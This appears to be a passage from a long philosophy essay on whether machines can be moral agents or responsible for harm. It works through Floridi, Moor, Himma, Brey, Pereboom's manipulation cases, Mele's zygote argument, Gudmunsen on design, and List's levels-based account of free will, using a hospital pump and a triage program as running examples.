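Floridi adds only one condition to agency to define moral agency: the agent must be able to do something that causes moral good or evil. He imagines a security camera filming two agents, H and W, as they look after patients. Both keep track of a patient's condition, decide what to do about it, and revise their procedures after successes and failures. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, and Floridi challenges anyone who denies that both are moral agents to tell them apart at this level.

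He measures how good a moral agent is by whether it stays within a limit. For a thermostat that learns to look after patients, the measure might be the gap between how well the patients are and how well they should be. For an email filter, it might be the percentage of messages it misfiles. People choose the limit, which requires ethical judgement.

Floridi agrees that blaming a machine would be ridiculous, but he thinks blame is separate from moral agency. An agent is *accountable* for a harm if it is the source of the harm. To be *responsible* as well, it must have had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father and then killed him without recognizing him, so he was accountable for the death but not responsible. Similarly, search-and-rescue dogs are the source of a great deal of good, although for them it is a game.

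This affects what we should do with a harmful machine. Floridi suggests that people could monitor and modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. He compares this to building higher banks along a river that floods, which nobody regards as punishing the river. Antivirus programs already offer similar choices for infected files. The hospital could correct the pump's software or take the pump off the ward without asking whether the pump deserved it.

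Floridi also hopes to end fruitless searches for a guilty individual. Finding one can be difficult because large teams write software, often with components from elsewhere, and other people maintain it for years. This difficulty contributes to what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias's claim that people become less responsible for technology as they lose control over it. Calling the machine accountable does not fill the gap, because accountability in Floridi's sense is not responsibility and at most tells us where to start repairs.

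### Acting well without free will

In 2007 Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson similarly distinguished doing the right thing from deserving credit for it. They think a machine could do the right thing and justify it with an acceptable ethical principle even if nobody could properly praise or blame it. They require more than Floridi and Sanders do, since Menace cannot justify anything. Behdadi and Munthe count the Andersons among those who want to revise the concept of moral agency partly because machines might come to reason and act better than the typical person.

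James Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, finds room for both weak and strong notions of an ethical agent:

1. Ethical impact agents do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
2. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
3. Explicit ethical agents can pick out what matters ethically in a range of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
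4. Full ethical agents can also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

The hospital pump is an impact agent, and if its designers capped the dose, it is also an implicit agent. It would be an explicit agent only if it could, for example, weigh the patient's pain against the danger to her breathing. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents. He says it is an interesting question whether a robot could ever be a full agent, but robot ethics can progress without an answer. We could judge how good an explicit agent is by comparing its decisions with those of humans or, better, by asking it to justify them.

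Moor also asks why anyone would need free will to act ethically. People are often thought to need it to resist temptation, but engineers could build a robot without temptations. He adds that nobody would say a chess program cannot play championship chess because it lacks free will. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine without free will could not make the right decisions, but it does not help with desert, because a chess program that plays badly does not deserve anything. On desert, Moor says only that we could hold a robot causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. He postpones the question of free will, while Floridi and Sanders try to do without it.

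In his 2009 paper on artificial agency, Himma takes being accountable for one's behaviour to be part of the meaning of "moral agent", and he thinks this requires two capacities. First, the agent must choose its acts freely, which means at the very least that it directly causes them. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. Second, the agent must know right from wrong, which requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic moral principles, and the ability to see which principles are relevant and apply them in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities presuppose consciousness, since praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

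Himma's disagreement with Floridi is partly verbal. He uses "accountable" to mean what Floridi means by "responsible", so he could grant that the software was the source of the overdose, and Floridi already grants that nobody should blame it. Himma's condition of free choice also requires little. At minimum, the agent must be the direct cause of what it does, and the software may well be the direct cause of the higher dose, so this condition does not clearly rule it out. His conditions of consciousness and knowledge of right and wrong give stronger grounds for excluding the pump.

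### Paint as a moral agent

Critics often complain that too many things satisfy Floridi and Sanders's definition. SmartPaint changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. Floridi says it is an agent at a level of abstraction that includes the vibrations but leaves out how the paint works. On a bridge it could prevent a disaster, so it would also be a moral agent. In an example he admits is contrived, he even says that a commercial game based on Menace would behave unethically if it kept losing after it should have learned, because it might then fail in the market.

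Floridi replies that most things are not agents at any level, and gives the example of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. He and Sanders accept that the main drawback of their approach is a larger class of moral agents. The drawback is minor if calling something a moral agent implies nothing about blame, but then the label is not very informative. From it, the hospital learns mostly that the pump can do harm and that its behaviour may change with experience. This is useful to know, since a pump that was safe when it left the factory may need further tests, but the hospital could know it without calling the pump a moral agent.

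Brey (2014) argues in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* that broad definitions of moral agency are also harmful. Traditionally, a moral agent can deliberate about right and wrong, other people expect her to behave morally, and she is responsible for what she does. If the term no longer implies these things, Brey says, we will pay less attention to them. For example, we can reason with a person, but we can only install, redesign or remove a speed bump. He would use "quasi-moral agents" for programs that may one day deliberate about morality without being responsible for anything.

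For everything else, Brey proposes structural ethics, which studies how people and things together produce good or bad results. Its moral factors can support a moral principle or work against it, either intentionally or by accident. Some affect outcomes directly and others affect how people behave. A speed bump and a pothole both slow drivers down, but only the speed bump is an intentional factor. In the hospital, the loose sensor was an accidental factor that worked against the patient's safety. The instruction to accept the pump's settings influenced the nurse's behaviour, and an alarm for slow breathing would have been an intentional factor in the patient's favour. Investigators could use these distinctions to decide what to redesign and which people should answer for the harm, since Brey thinks only humans can bear responsibility.

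Brey leaves free will to what he calls individual ethics, which is about people's choices and deliberations. He notes the general belief that people have free will and bear ultimate responsibility for their actions, but does not defend it. His approach therefore keeps the free will dispute out of the analysis of the pump, though the dispute still bears on any judgement about the nurse.

### Wrongdoing without blame

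Himma's account suggests another objection. If nobody could blame the software for the overdose, perhaps it did nothing wrong, and the overdose was merely a misfortune or an equipment fault. Floridi rejects the underlying assumption that every moral judgement about an act is a judgement about responsibility. Parents, for instance, judge what their small children do before they are old enough to be responsible.

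He is right that one kind of judgement can apply without the other, but his examples don't quite show that a machine can do wrong. The child is becoming a responsible agent, and Oedipus would have been responsible if he had known what he was doing. The dogs do good, but it would be strange to say that a dog has done wrong if it fails to find anyone. The idea of a limit doesn't show that a machine can do wrong either. If a lift cable stretches further than the safety rules allow, it has exceeded a limit that people set on ethical grounds, and we call it defective. A pump, unlike a cable, can learn, but it is not obvious why learning would turn a defect into wrongdoing.

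However, responsibility sceptics think nobody deserves blame. If they accept the objection's premise that an act can be wrong only when someone deserves blame for it, they have to say that no murder has ever been wrong. To avoid this, they have to agree with Floridi that wrongdoing is possible without deserved blame, at least for humans. The objection will therefore mainly appeal to people who already believe that normal adults deserve blame, which is disputed in the free will debate.

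### Who chooses the level

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to reach a less radical conclusion. In their account, a learning program may look like a moral agent at the user's level but not at the designer's. They argue that the designer would remain responsible even if the program changed so much that nobody could still recognise her original intentions in it, because the constraints she built in are a major influence on how it changes.

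Floridi says we can rank levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. But which level is most informative depends on what we want to know. A nurse deciding whether to trust the pump needs to know how it has behaved, while an investigator who suspects that the maker was careless needs to look at the design. The maker has an obvious interest in using the level at which the pump acts for itself. Floridi would not accept this as an excuse, since he thinks people are responsible for the artificial agents they create. But his three conditions do not determine which level to use when we are looking for someone to hold responsible.

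The choice of level also limits what the story of H and W can prove. A camera does not record whether someone is conscious or free, so H and W will look alike if they behave alike, whatever else is true of them. Floridi sticks to what we can observe because nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, objects that how we should treat machines depends on what is true of them, so our uncertainty gives us no reason to stop trying to find out. Behdadi and Munthe attribute another option to Johansson, which is to keep saying that a moral agent must have mental states, but to treat anything that behaves as if it has them as a moral agent. The difficulty of knowing other minds therefore does not by itself show that we should change the definition.

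### Where free will comes back

Floridi answers the objection that machines are not free by saying that they are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. He writes that they "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", and he thinks they could have chosen differently because they have information and meet his three conditions. He thinks this lets him avoid the debate about determinism, which he regards as endless.

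On Floridi's account, a system typically looks non-deterministic because the chosen level of abstraction leaves out whatever would settle its next state. This does not seem to answer incompatibilists, who want to know whether *anything* settles it, including things the observer has left out. And "could have acted differently had they chosen differently" is a traditional compatibilist interpretation of "could have", so if moral agency required freedom, Floridi would be taking the compatibilists' side.

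But he does not need this reply, because none of the three conditions mentions freedom. Menace would meet them at the tournament level even if the laws of physics had already determined which bead the operator would draw. Floridi and Sanders therefore escape the free will dispute to the extent that libertarians, compatibilists and sceptics could all agree that the pump's software was the source of the overdose, that the dose exceeded the limit and that the hospital should withdraw the pump.

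The disagreement over free will still matters when the patient's family asks who is to blame. Their question is about responsibility, and saying that responsibility requires the right intentional states does not answer it. Philosophers who disagree about free will can agree that H knew what he was doing and meant to kill the patient, and still disagree about whether he deserves to suffer for it. Floridi remarks that praise and blame often have educational or social purposes, which would make some responsibility forward-looking, but he does not say that all of it is. Tollon, who builds on Floridi and Sanders's account, thinks that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it. This avoids the problem of how to punish a machine, but leaves open whether "responsible" implies that the machine deserves anything.

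If W had killed the patient instead, the hospital could modify or delete it. Most people would be horrified if the hospital treated H like that, and would want a court to try him and perhaps send him to prison. Accountability cannot explain the difference, because H and W would be accountable in the same sense. Part of the explanation may be that H can suffer and has rights. Whether H, unlike W, also deserves punishment depends on what his responsibility involves, and philosophers who disagree about free will disagree about that too.

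## Autonomy, and whether a designed system can be the source of its acts

If a court tried H for killing his patient, his lawyer might argue that H's parents and teachers made him the man he is. Courts rarely acquit anyone for that reason. Yet many writers on machine ethics accept a similar excuse for W. They think a machine cannot be responsible for what it does, however intelligent it is, because people decided how it would behave.

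The excuse is about moral autonomy, or governing oneself. W could be very autonomous in the engineers' sense and still have the excuse, though even that sense is harder to define than it looks.

### Running without human control

Tollon's objection to the engineering sense of autonomy relies on Alterman's argument in *Rethinking Autonomy* (2000) that developers share the credit for a system's intelligence because the system keeps moving between development and use. Alterman criticises AI researchers who treat a system as fully independent once it is in use, even though they keep adjusting it in response to its users. Tollon suggests asking instead in what ways a system's behaviour is independent of its designers.

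Alterman's description still fits the large language models that companies trained and released in 2025 and 2026. A company trains a model, tests it, releases it, studies how people use it, and trains the next version partly on what it finds. The model's parameters do not usually change while people are using it, so most of the learning still happens during development.

Machines now do more of the preparation than they did in 2000, though. Developers use models to write training examples, grade other models' answers and write some of the software. A released model may also work for hours on one task and correct its own mistakes. Tollon accepts that a future machine could be autonomous in the engineering sense if it set its own goals and updated its own programming, and he suspects that such machines are inevitable. Models already help with the updating, but people still choose the purpose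 of the training.

Alterman is right that the credit is shared, but a system can still be independent between adjustments, like the pump that goes back to the workshop every month. We should judge how independent a system is by how long it runs before anyone checks it and what it can do in that time, though we learn little from this about whether it governs itself.

### Governing oneself

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) treats moral autonomy as the control that responsibility requires. He thinks a self-driving car lacks this autonomy, even though nobody steers it, because it doesn't choose its destination or decide for itself to obey the rules of the road.

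In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that ethics constrains an autonomous agent from the inside, an idea they take from deontological ethics, the tradition that bases morality on duties. A machine that ignored ethics would therefore not be fully autonomous. They attribute the fear of autonomous machines to a different idea of autonomy, in which an agent sets its own agenda, free from ethical constraints. Even on Hooker and Kim's view, if engineers put the constraint in the machine, someone could still ask whether it belongs to the machine or to the engineers.

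### The argument from design

The argument that a machine cannot be the source of its acts goes roughly like this:

1. A designed system has the aims and dispositions it has because other agents gave them to it.
2. A system that gets its aims and dispositions from other agents in this way is not the source of what it does.
3. Only the source of an act can be responsible for it.
4. So a designed system cannot be responsible for what it does.

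Johnson relies on something like this when she says that computers will always be products of human behaviour, no matter how independently they act. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä defend the argument more fully. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that robots cannot have the relevant kind of autonomy because they are products of engineering. In an earlier paper, they grant that engineers might give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, but they think it still would not be a moral agent, because engineering its character is too much like manipulating a person.

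Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation. He says a machine may choose what to do, but its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choice. This argument seems to apply to companies too, because people set them up for a purpose, yet Courtenage thinks a company can be responsible for poisoning a river. He replies that a company makes its decisions through human members, who can choose freely, while a machine has no such members. He also concedes that if designers specified a machine only in very general terms, it might have enough freedom left to be responsible.

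The argument depends on a definition of design that covers robots but not people. Gudmunsen says that to design something is to make or modify it intentionally so that it has a function. Evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood, but not intentionally, so it did not design them. He adds that the function has to explain a reasonable amount of what the thing does. A geneticist who changes one gene in an embryo to protect the future child from cancer has not designed a person, because her purpose will explain hardly anything the child does.

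### The reply from genes and upbringing

Critics reply that this would exclude people as well. Thomas Powers, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, likens the DNA that children inherit from their parents to "software and hardware", and says that we could also represent what children learn from their upbringing as instructions from outside. Behdadi and Munthe find versions of this reply in several other writers, including Sullins. Some add that a machine, like a person, could revise the rules its makers gave it as it gained experience, and would then be only "weakly programmed".

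This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that H is responsible and W is not. But it shows only that we should treat the two alike unless they differ in a relevant way. Someone could respond by excusing H too, as responsibility sceptics do. Powers's comparison therefore leads back to a dispute about humans, in which philosophers have for decades used thought experiments about designed people to examine whether anyone is responsible.

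### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's main argument against compatibilism is about a Professor Plum, who decides to murder a woman called White for his own advantage, and does so. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out four versions of the story. In all of them, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists propose. The murder is in character for him, since selfish reasons generally weigh heavily with him. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He can respond to reasons, and would have let White live if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He often acts morally when he has little to gain by not doing so. The versions differ in how he came to decide:

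1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so if they had left him alone.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They intended this to lead him, in his present circumstances, to decide to kill White.
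3. Nobody touched Plum's brain. His community trained him to reason selfishly, and completed the training before he was able to prevent it or change its effects.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature settle that he will reason selfishly and decide to kill White.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility. The main difference between Cases 1 and 2 is the delay, and it would be arbitrary to excuse Plum if the neuroscientists acted a few seconds before his decision but not if they acted forty years before. Pereboom sees nothing in Case 3 that could make Plum responsible if he is not responsible in Case 2. In Case 4, no other agent makes Plum selfish, but Pereboom does not think this matters either. He imagines a machine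 that came into existence by chance doing to Plum what the neuroscientists did. Plum still seems not to be responsible, so the excuse cannot depend on another agent having made him selfish.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. If so, an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world does not deserve blame in the basic desert sense, even if he meets every condition compatibilists have proposed.

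A trained machine is most like Plum in Case 2, and a child is most like Plum in Case 3. Powers and Pereboom therefore agree that the difference between programming and upbringing does not matter. Powers reasons from people, whom he takes to be responsible, to machines, while Pereboom starts with a case in which scientists have tampered with a man's brain and reasons toward ordinary people.

### Diana and Ernie

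Alfred Mele's zygote argument leaves out the intermediate cases. Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its entire present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who judges after careful thought that he should bring the event about. She assembles the zygote, and thirty years later the man, Ernie, does what she wanted. The argument has two premises:

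1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible.
2. Ernie's zygote does not differ in any way that matters for responsibility from a normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible. In the original story, Diana cares about only one of Ernie's acts, so someone might excuse him for that act and hold him responsible for everything else he does. Mele also considers a version in which Diana plans everything Ernie will do. That version is closer to the argument from design, which would excuse a robot for everything it does.

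Ernie differs from Beth, another of Mele's characters. Beth is a philosopher with many interests outside her work. Her dean wants her to be more like Ann, who enjoys working all day, and hires scientists to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Afterwards Beth works as hard as Ann and is happy about it. Diana did not replace any of Ernie's values, because he did not exist before she made the zygote.

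### Two compatibilist replies

Compatibilists can accept that the manipulated agent is responsible, or find a difference between him and ordinary people. Michael McKenna calls these the hard-line and soft-line replies.

McKenna defends the hard line by going through Pereboom's cases in the opposite order. He says it is not clear at the outset that Plum is not responsible in Case 4. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, it is not clear in Case 1 either. Pereboom answers that someone undecided about Case 4 may consider the inquiry closed, or she may still be looking for considerations that would settle it. He thinks only the second attitude is reasonable, and that someone who has it should let Case 1 influence her judgment about Case 4.

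This seems a fair answer to McKenna's agnostic. It is less effective against a compatibilist who is confident about Case 4 because she has already considered determinism and found it harmless. She can reasonably give up her intuition about Case 1, though many people will find the result hard to believe.

The soft-line reply keeps that intuition, but it depends on finding the right difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main worry is that any such difference may apply only to the existing stories, so a critic could write a new story that lacks it.

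### Whether history matters

The choice between these replies often depends on whether a person's history matters to her responsibility. On a non-historical account, only her present make-up counts. Harry Frankfurt, for example, asks whether she acts on desires she identifies with. Beth does, so she is as responsible as Ann. Frankfurt sees "no paradox" in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Gary Watson agrees, and doubts that a purposeful cause could threaten freedom in a way that a natural cause with the same effect does not. If they are right, a designed machine is responsible whenever it has the make-up that makes a person responsible.

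On a historical account, autonomy requires the right present make-up, but it also depends on how the person came to have it. Mele thinks Beth lost her autonomy when the scientists replaced her values. John Martin Fischer says that the process leading to a person's behaviour must be her own, and that in Case 1 it is not Plum's. But he thinks Plum *is* responsible in Case 2, because the scientists programmed him from the start and he has never reasoned in any other way. Mele similarly says that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä appeal to history themselves, but the best-known historical accounts don't support the argument from design, because in Case 2 and in Ernie's case the designers overrode nothing.

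They do count against some later changes, which makes Alterman's cycle relevant again. Suppose a company releases a program that puts patients' safety first, and a year later retrains it to put costs first. If the program already had values of its own, the company did to it what the scientists did to Beth, but if it had none, the retraining was more design. Companies train their models in several stages and then retrain them, and it would be very difficult to say at which stage, if any, a model first has values that someone could override.

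### Gudmunsen's difference

Hakli and Mäkelä need to identify a kind of history that robots have and people lack, and Gudmunsen proposes one. He says a person is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of her doing it. He borrows the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. For example, a woman's decision to go home is the causal source of her going if, in a wide range of circumstances, she goes when she decides to and stays when she doesn't, and nothing else predicts what she does more reliably. If a kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided, he is the source instead.

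Gudmunsen counts only other agents because of an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The driver is still to blame even if the pothole turns out to be the causal source of the crash. Gudmunsen does not require the other agent to intend the result, since he thinks people can manipulate others by accident.

This lets him distinguish parents from designers. Parents decide to have a child, but chance and evolution mostly determine what the child is like, and the parents' decision does not reliably lead to any particular thing she does later. Diana's work on the zygote does reliably lead to particular acts, at least in the version where she plans everything. Gudmunsen thinks that engineers are usually in Diana's position. If they had wanted a machine to do something else, they would have built it differently, and if circumstances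 had been different, they would have adjusted it to achieve the same purpose. He concludes that no existing designed system is autonomous, including those produced by ordinary machine learning. However, he thinks designers could avoid being the source of a machine's acts by letting it evolve. Choosing its desires at random might also work in principle, but he doubts that the result would be a coherent agent.

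On this account, a person can lack responsibility just as a machine can. Gudmunsen says that a child whose parents or cult indoctrinated her from birth would probably not be responsible. An ordinary child can still be responsible because other people are the source of only some of her habits and tastes.

Two cases make the proposal hard to accept as it stands. Mele imagines that Beth gets Ann's values by passing through an electrical field, and thinks she has lost her autonomy just as surely as if scientists had changed her. The proposal implies that she keeps it unless somebody arranged the field. Gudmunsen accepts this and compares it to the bad luck of being born in Nazi Germany, which does not excuse people for what they do. But Beth wakes up with her new values, without the years that someone born there can spend growing into hers and questioning them. Pereboom's designerless machine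 raises the same difficulty.

The conclusion about machine learning also seems too quick. The makers of the hospital pump are plausibly the source of its general habit of keeping patients calm, since they would have fixed it if it had not done so. They are less plausibly the source of one strange dose that they neither wanted nor foresaw. A slightly different set of past patients might have led to a different dose, even if the makers had done everything the same way. If so, the makers would not be the source of some of the pump's mistakes, and the argument from design would fail for those mistakes, though the pump might still lack the understanding that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen does not measure how strongly a learned system's behaviour depends on its designers' choices, which probably varies between systems and acts.

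### The nurse and the program

Ruth works in an emergency department, where she decides which patients need a doctor. Her parents praised her for finishing things quickly, and her first hospital rewarded nurses who kept waiting times short. Another hospital uses a program for the same job. The program's developers trained it on thousands of past cases and rewarded it for short waits. Ruth and the program now have the same dispositions. Both care a little too much about speed, both prefer to work that way, and both would slow down if a doctor gave them a good reason. One night each sends home a man with chest pains, and both men die.

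To isolate the question of autonomy, suppose that the program understands what it is doing as well as Ruth does, and has anything else that responsibility requires. The theories then give these verdicts:

| View | Ruth | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson: only present make-up counts | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer and Mele: nobody may have overridden the agent's own values or way of reasoning | Responsible | Responsible, unless retraining did this |
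| Gudmunsen: no other agent may be the causal source | Responsible, unless her upbringing was indoctrination | Not responsible |
| Libertarianism | Responsible if her decision was open in the right way | Responsible only if its decision was open in the same way |
| Responsibility scepticism | Not responsible in the basic desert sense | Not responsible in the basic desert sense |

In the last two rows, design makes no difference. A libertarian would excuse the program if the past and the laws of nature settled its decision, even if nobody had designed it. She would also excuse Ruth if Ruth's decision were settled that way, but she believes people's decisions sometimes aren't. A sceptic excuses both because neither controls what made them the way they are.

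Studying the program more closely would not settle which of these rows is right, because the example already specifies how the program works and how its developers trained it, and the theories still disagree. The dispute about humans therefore changes the verdict on a machine like this one. If Frankfurt, Watson, Fischer or Mele is right about Plum and Ernie, the dead man's family could properly blame the program. If Gudmunsen is right, they could not, although the family of Ruth's patient could properly blame Ruth. If Pereboom is right, neither family could properly blame anyone in the basic desert sense.

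As with the landmine, the dispute matters much less for a simple pump that turns a pulse reading into a dose, because compatibilists of every kind would not hold the pump responsible, regardless of who designed it.

The dispute also affects what engineers would have to do to build a responsible machine. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that this is possible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though harder on some. On Frankfurt's view, the engineers would only have to give the machine the right make-up. On Fischer's and Mele's, they would also have to leave its values alone once it had some. On the view Gudmunsen defended in 2023, they would probably have to let it evolve. Sceptics would say that the machine could never deserve blame, whatever the engineers did.

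## Free will defined so that a machine could have it

Engineers trying to build a responsible machine could not tell whether they had succeeded without knowing which theory of responsibility is true. Christian List thinks free will is easier. Judges and social scientists already use a notion of free will that works well enough for their purposes, and he proposes judging whether a machine meets it in the same way we would judge a person. If this works, the dispute over free will is about a more demanding notion, and machine ethicists don't have to wait for it to be resolved.

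### The intentional stance

List builds on Dennett's work on how we predict what things will do. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move by calculating how electricity will flow through its chips, which Dennett called taking the physical stance, but no human could finish the calculation. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do whatever makes sense in that position. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, we can predict that it will take the queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and we use it on each other all the time.

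Dennett held that anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is an intentional system by definition. The word "usefully" excludes objects such as stones. We could say that a stone stays where it is because it wants to, but this would not help us predict anything we couldn't predict already.

List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. He therefore treats a good intentional explanation as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, though she could have the ability without the licence. His test for free will is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. In a 2024 draft, List set a stricter test, requiring this view of the system to be "explanatorily indispensable". An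 engineer might well find it helpful to describe a program as choosing without finding it indispensable, so the newer test is probably easier for machines to pass.

### List's three conditions

On List's account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
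3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

None of these mentions a brain. List understands a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of ways they could be. A machine could have both if it has internal states that function in these ways.

List defends the second condition by appealing to how intentional explanations work. An economist who explains why a shopper bought rice assumes that the shopper could have bought something else, compared the options and picked one because of her preferences. If she had no options, her preferences could not explain her choice. People also tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction when it could have stopped. List therefore argues that when we explain a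 system's behaviour as an agent's, we already assume that it has alternatives.

List's argument may prove less than he wants. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to talk to, and who gladly stays, unaware of the lock. We would explain his staying by what he wanted, although he could not have left. The explanation seems to require only that he thought he had a choice. List could fairly answer that the man did have an alternative, since he could have tried the door. But then we need a separate account of what is really open to an agent, and List does try to give one.

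The third condition relies on an account of causes that List developed with Peter Menzies. Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Her intention is a difference-making cause of the movement if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised it.

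The exact state of her neurons does not qualify as the cause because it fails the first counterfactual. If a few of them had fired slightly differently, she would most likely still have intended to vote yes, and her arm would still have gone up. List agrees that her brain implements her intention, but he argues that the movement depends on the intention rather than on the exact neural state. This is why a colleague who wants to change her vote will try to change her intention by giving her an argument.

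### A toy system with two levels

The second condition looks incompatible with determinism. Compatibilists usually respond by interpreting "could have" conditionally, as Floridi does when he says that machines could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) rejects that interpretation and requires the alternatives to be possible outright. If a man's obsession is so deep that he cannot even try to do anything else, it may still be true that he would have succeeded if he had tried. The conditional interpretation then implies that he could have done otherwise, which seems wrong. List also thinks that a general ability is not enough, since a pianist who can normally play a sonata perfectly may freeze at an audition and be unable to play it there.

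He accepts that in a deterministic world only one future is *physically* possible, but denies that this leaves only one action possible *for the agent*. A very small system is enough to show how an agent in such a world could have more than one possible action.

Imagine a system that lasts for two moments. Described in full detail, it starts in micro-state a1 or a2. State a1 always leads to b, and a2 always to c. Suppose a less detailed description treats a1 and a2 as the same macro-state, A, and calls the results B and C.

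| Level | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| Micro | a1, then b; a2, then c |
| Macro | A, then B; A, then C |

A system is deterministic if no two of its possible histories agree up to some moment and then diverge. Here the same system is deterministic at the micro level, because the micro-histories differ from the beginning, and indeterministic at the macro level, because both macro-histories begin with A and then one goes to B and the other to C.

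List then says that something is possible at a moment if it happens in at least one history that agrees with the actual history up to that moment. Suppose the system is in a1. At the micro level, only b is possible. At the macro level, the history so far is just A, so B and C are both possible.

List applies this to people by treating physics as the micro level and our best theory of human action as the macro level. Every difference in what a person thinks or wants requires some physical difference, but many physical states can realise the same thoughts and wants. A person's psychological state may therefore be compatible with several physical futures, so that she returns a wallet she has found in some and keeps it in others. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, published on The Brains Blog, List concludes that we cannot ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level.

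The model proves that the two claims are consistent, but not that people fit the model. If a2 had also led to b, A would always have led to B, and the macro level would have been deterministic too. Whether human psychology leaves several actions open is a question for science, and List accepts that new discoveries could force us to give up his view.

### Whether the openness is only ignorance

An obvious objection is that A leaves B and C open only for someone who doesn't know whether the system is in a1 or a2, since each of those states leads to only one future. Our uncertainty about what the woman with the wallet will do doesn't make her free.

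*More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019), a post on Why Evolution Is True, a blog critical of List, quotes his reply. He compares psychology to weather forecasting. He says meteorologists leave out individual air molecules because they need to focus on the regularities that matter, and that this is "not driven by ignorance on our part". Weather does not exist at the level of single molecules, so a meteorologist who knew where every molecule was would still have to ignore most of that information to describe a storm.

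We can test this reply with a shuffled pack of cards. A poker player treats the next card as open, but the order of the pack is already settled, and nobody thinks the top card is free to be a king. List can explain why human choice is different. The order of the cards is an ordinary, large-scale fact about the pack, so the next card seems open only because the player is ignorant of a fact at her own level of description. A complete description of a woman's psychology would leave out the positions of her molecules, and a psychologist who had it might still not know what she will do.

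So the openness in List's model is a real feature of the system, not just a gap in someone's knowledge. But an incompatibilist can grant this and restate the consequence argument across the two levels. The woman is in fact in a1, and she never had a choice about that. She also has no choice about whether a1 leads to her returning the wallet. By the rule in the original argument, she therefore has no choice about returning it. List would say this mixes two levels, because what she can do is a question for the theory of agency, and a1 is not part of that theory. The incompatibilist will answer that the woman has a body as well as a psychology, and that a1 was enough to settle what she did, whichever theory it belongs to.

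Other philosophers have raised similar objections. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, concede that List's model is formally consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* objects that List does not address the traditional problem and leaves determinism as a worry. These critics seem right that the traditional problem survives. List has described a sense of "possible" in which determinism leaves us alternatives, and it may be the sense that psychologists and economists need. But it takes a further argument to show that alternatives in this sense are enough for someone to deserve blame.

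### A thermostat, a chess program and a pharmacy agent

We could say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer and chooses to turn on the heating. List doesn't count this as free will, because we can explain the thermostat's behaviour equally well, and more simply, by treating it as a mechanical switch. He requires the explanation in terms of beliefs, desires and choices to be clearly better than the alternative.

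He says the same about a chess program. It considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like choosing. But we could also describe the program as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choices or goals. He admits in a footnote that if we can't state the rule without the program's scoring function, we may not have got rid of the goals.

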